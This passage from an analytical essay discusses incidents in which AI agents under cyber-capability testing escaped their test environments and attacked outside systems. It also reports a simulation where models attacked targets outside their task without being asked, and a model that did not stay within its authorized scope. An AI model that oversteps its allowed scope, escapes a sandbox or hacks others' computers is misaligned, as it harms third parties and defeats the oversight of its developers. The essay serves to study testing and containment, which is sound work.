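The last two rows support the critics of model-level testing. A score for hacking ability doesn't show whether the test environment has a way out or how quickly staff will notice an attack. Carlucci and colleagues had described almost the same danger in their imaginary company, where the order to stop an agent comes only after the damage. The incidents also undermine the idea that a test takes place before any deployment context exists. These agents already had tools, a goal and a connection to other people's computers, so the test was itself a use of the model that needed a hazard analysis.

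Defenders of capability testing can cite the first row as support. A model that couldn't hack would have done no harm in the same badly configured environment, and the developers ran these tests because they suspected that their models could hack. The second row also partly supports them. In September, the UK institute reported on a simulation in which models had the opportunity to attack targets outside their task without being asked. An early version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. If both models faced the same simulation, the difference must have come largely from the models. OpenAI had switched off Astra's cyber filters for the test, so its rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

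The break-ins required both a capable agent and a way out of the test environment, so asking how much of the blame belongs to the model isn't very useful. It is more practical to compare what OpenAI could have learned from each kind of evidence in June. A capability test could have shown that its agents would be dangerous if they escaped, and an inspection of the test environment could have shown whether they could escape.

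The companies responded at both levels. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments for several weeks while it improved its security. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. That decision relied on testing the model, but the tests measured its tendencies rather than its maximum capabilities.

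OpenAI's governance framework, published about six weeks before the July attack, covered some internal uses of its models, but only for risks from AI getting around oversight. It is unclear whether a test run counts as internal use under that wording, though the distinction made no difference to Hugging Face.
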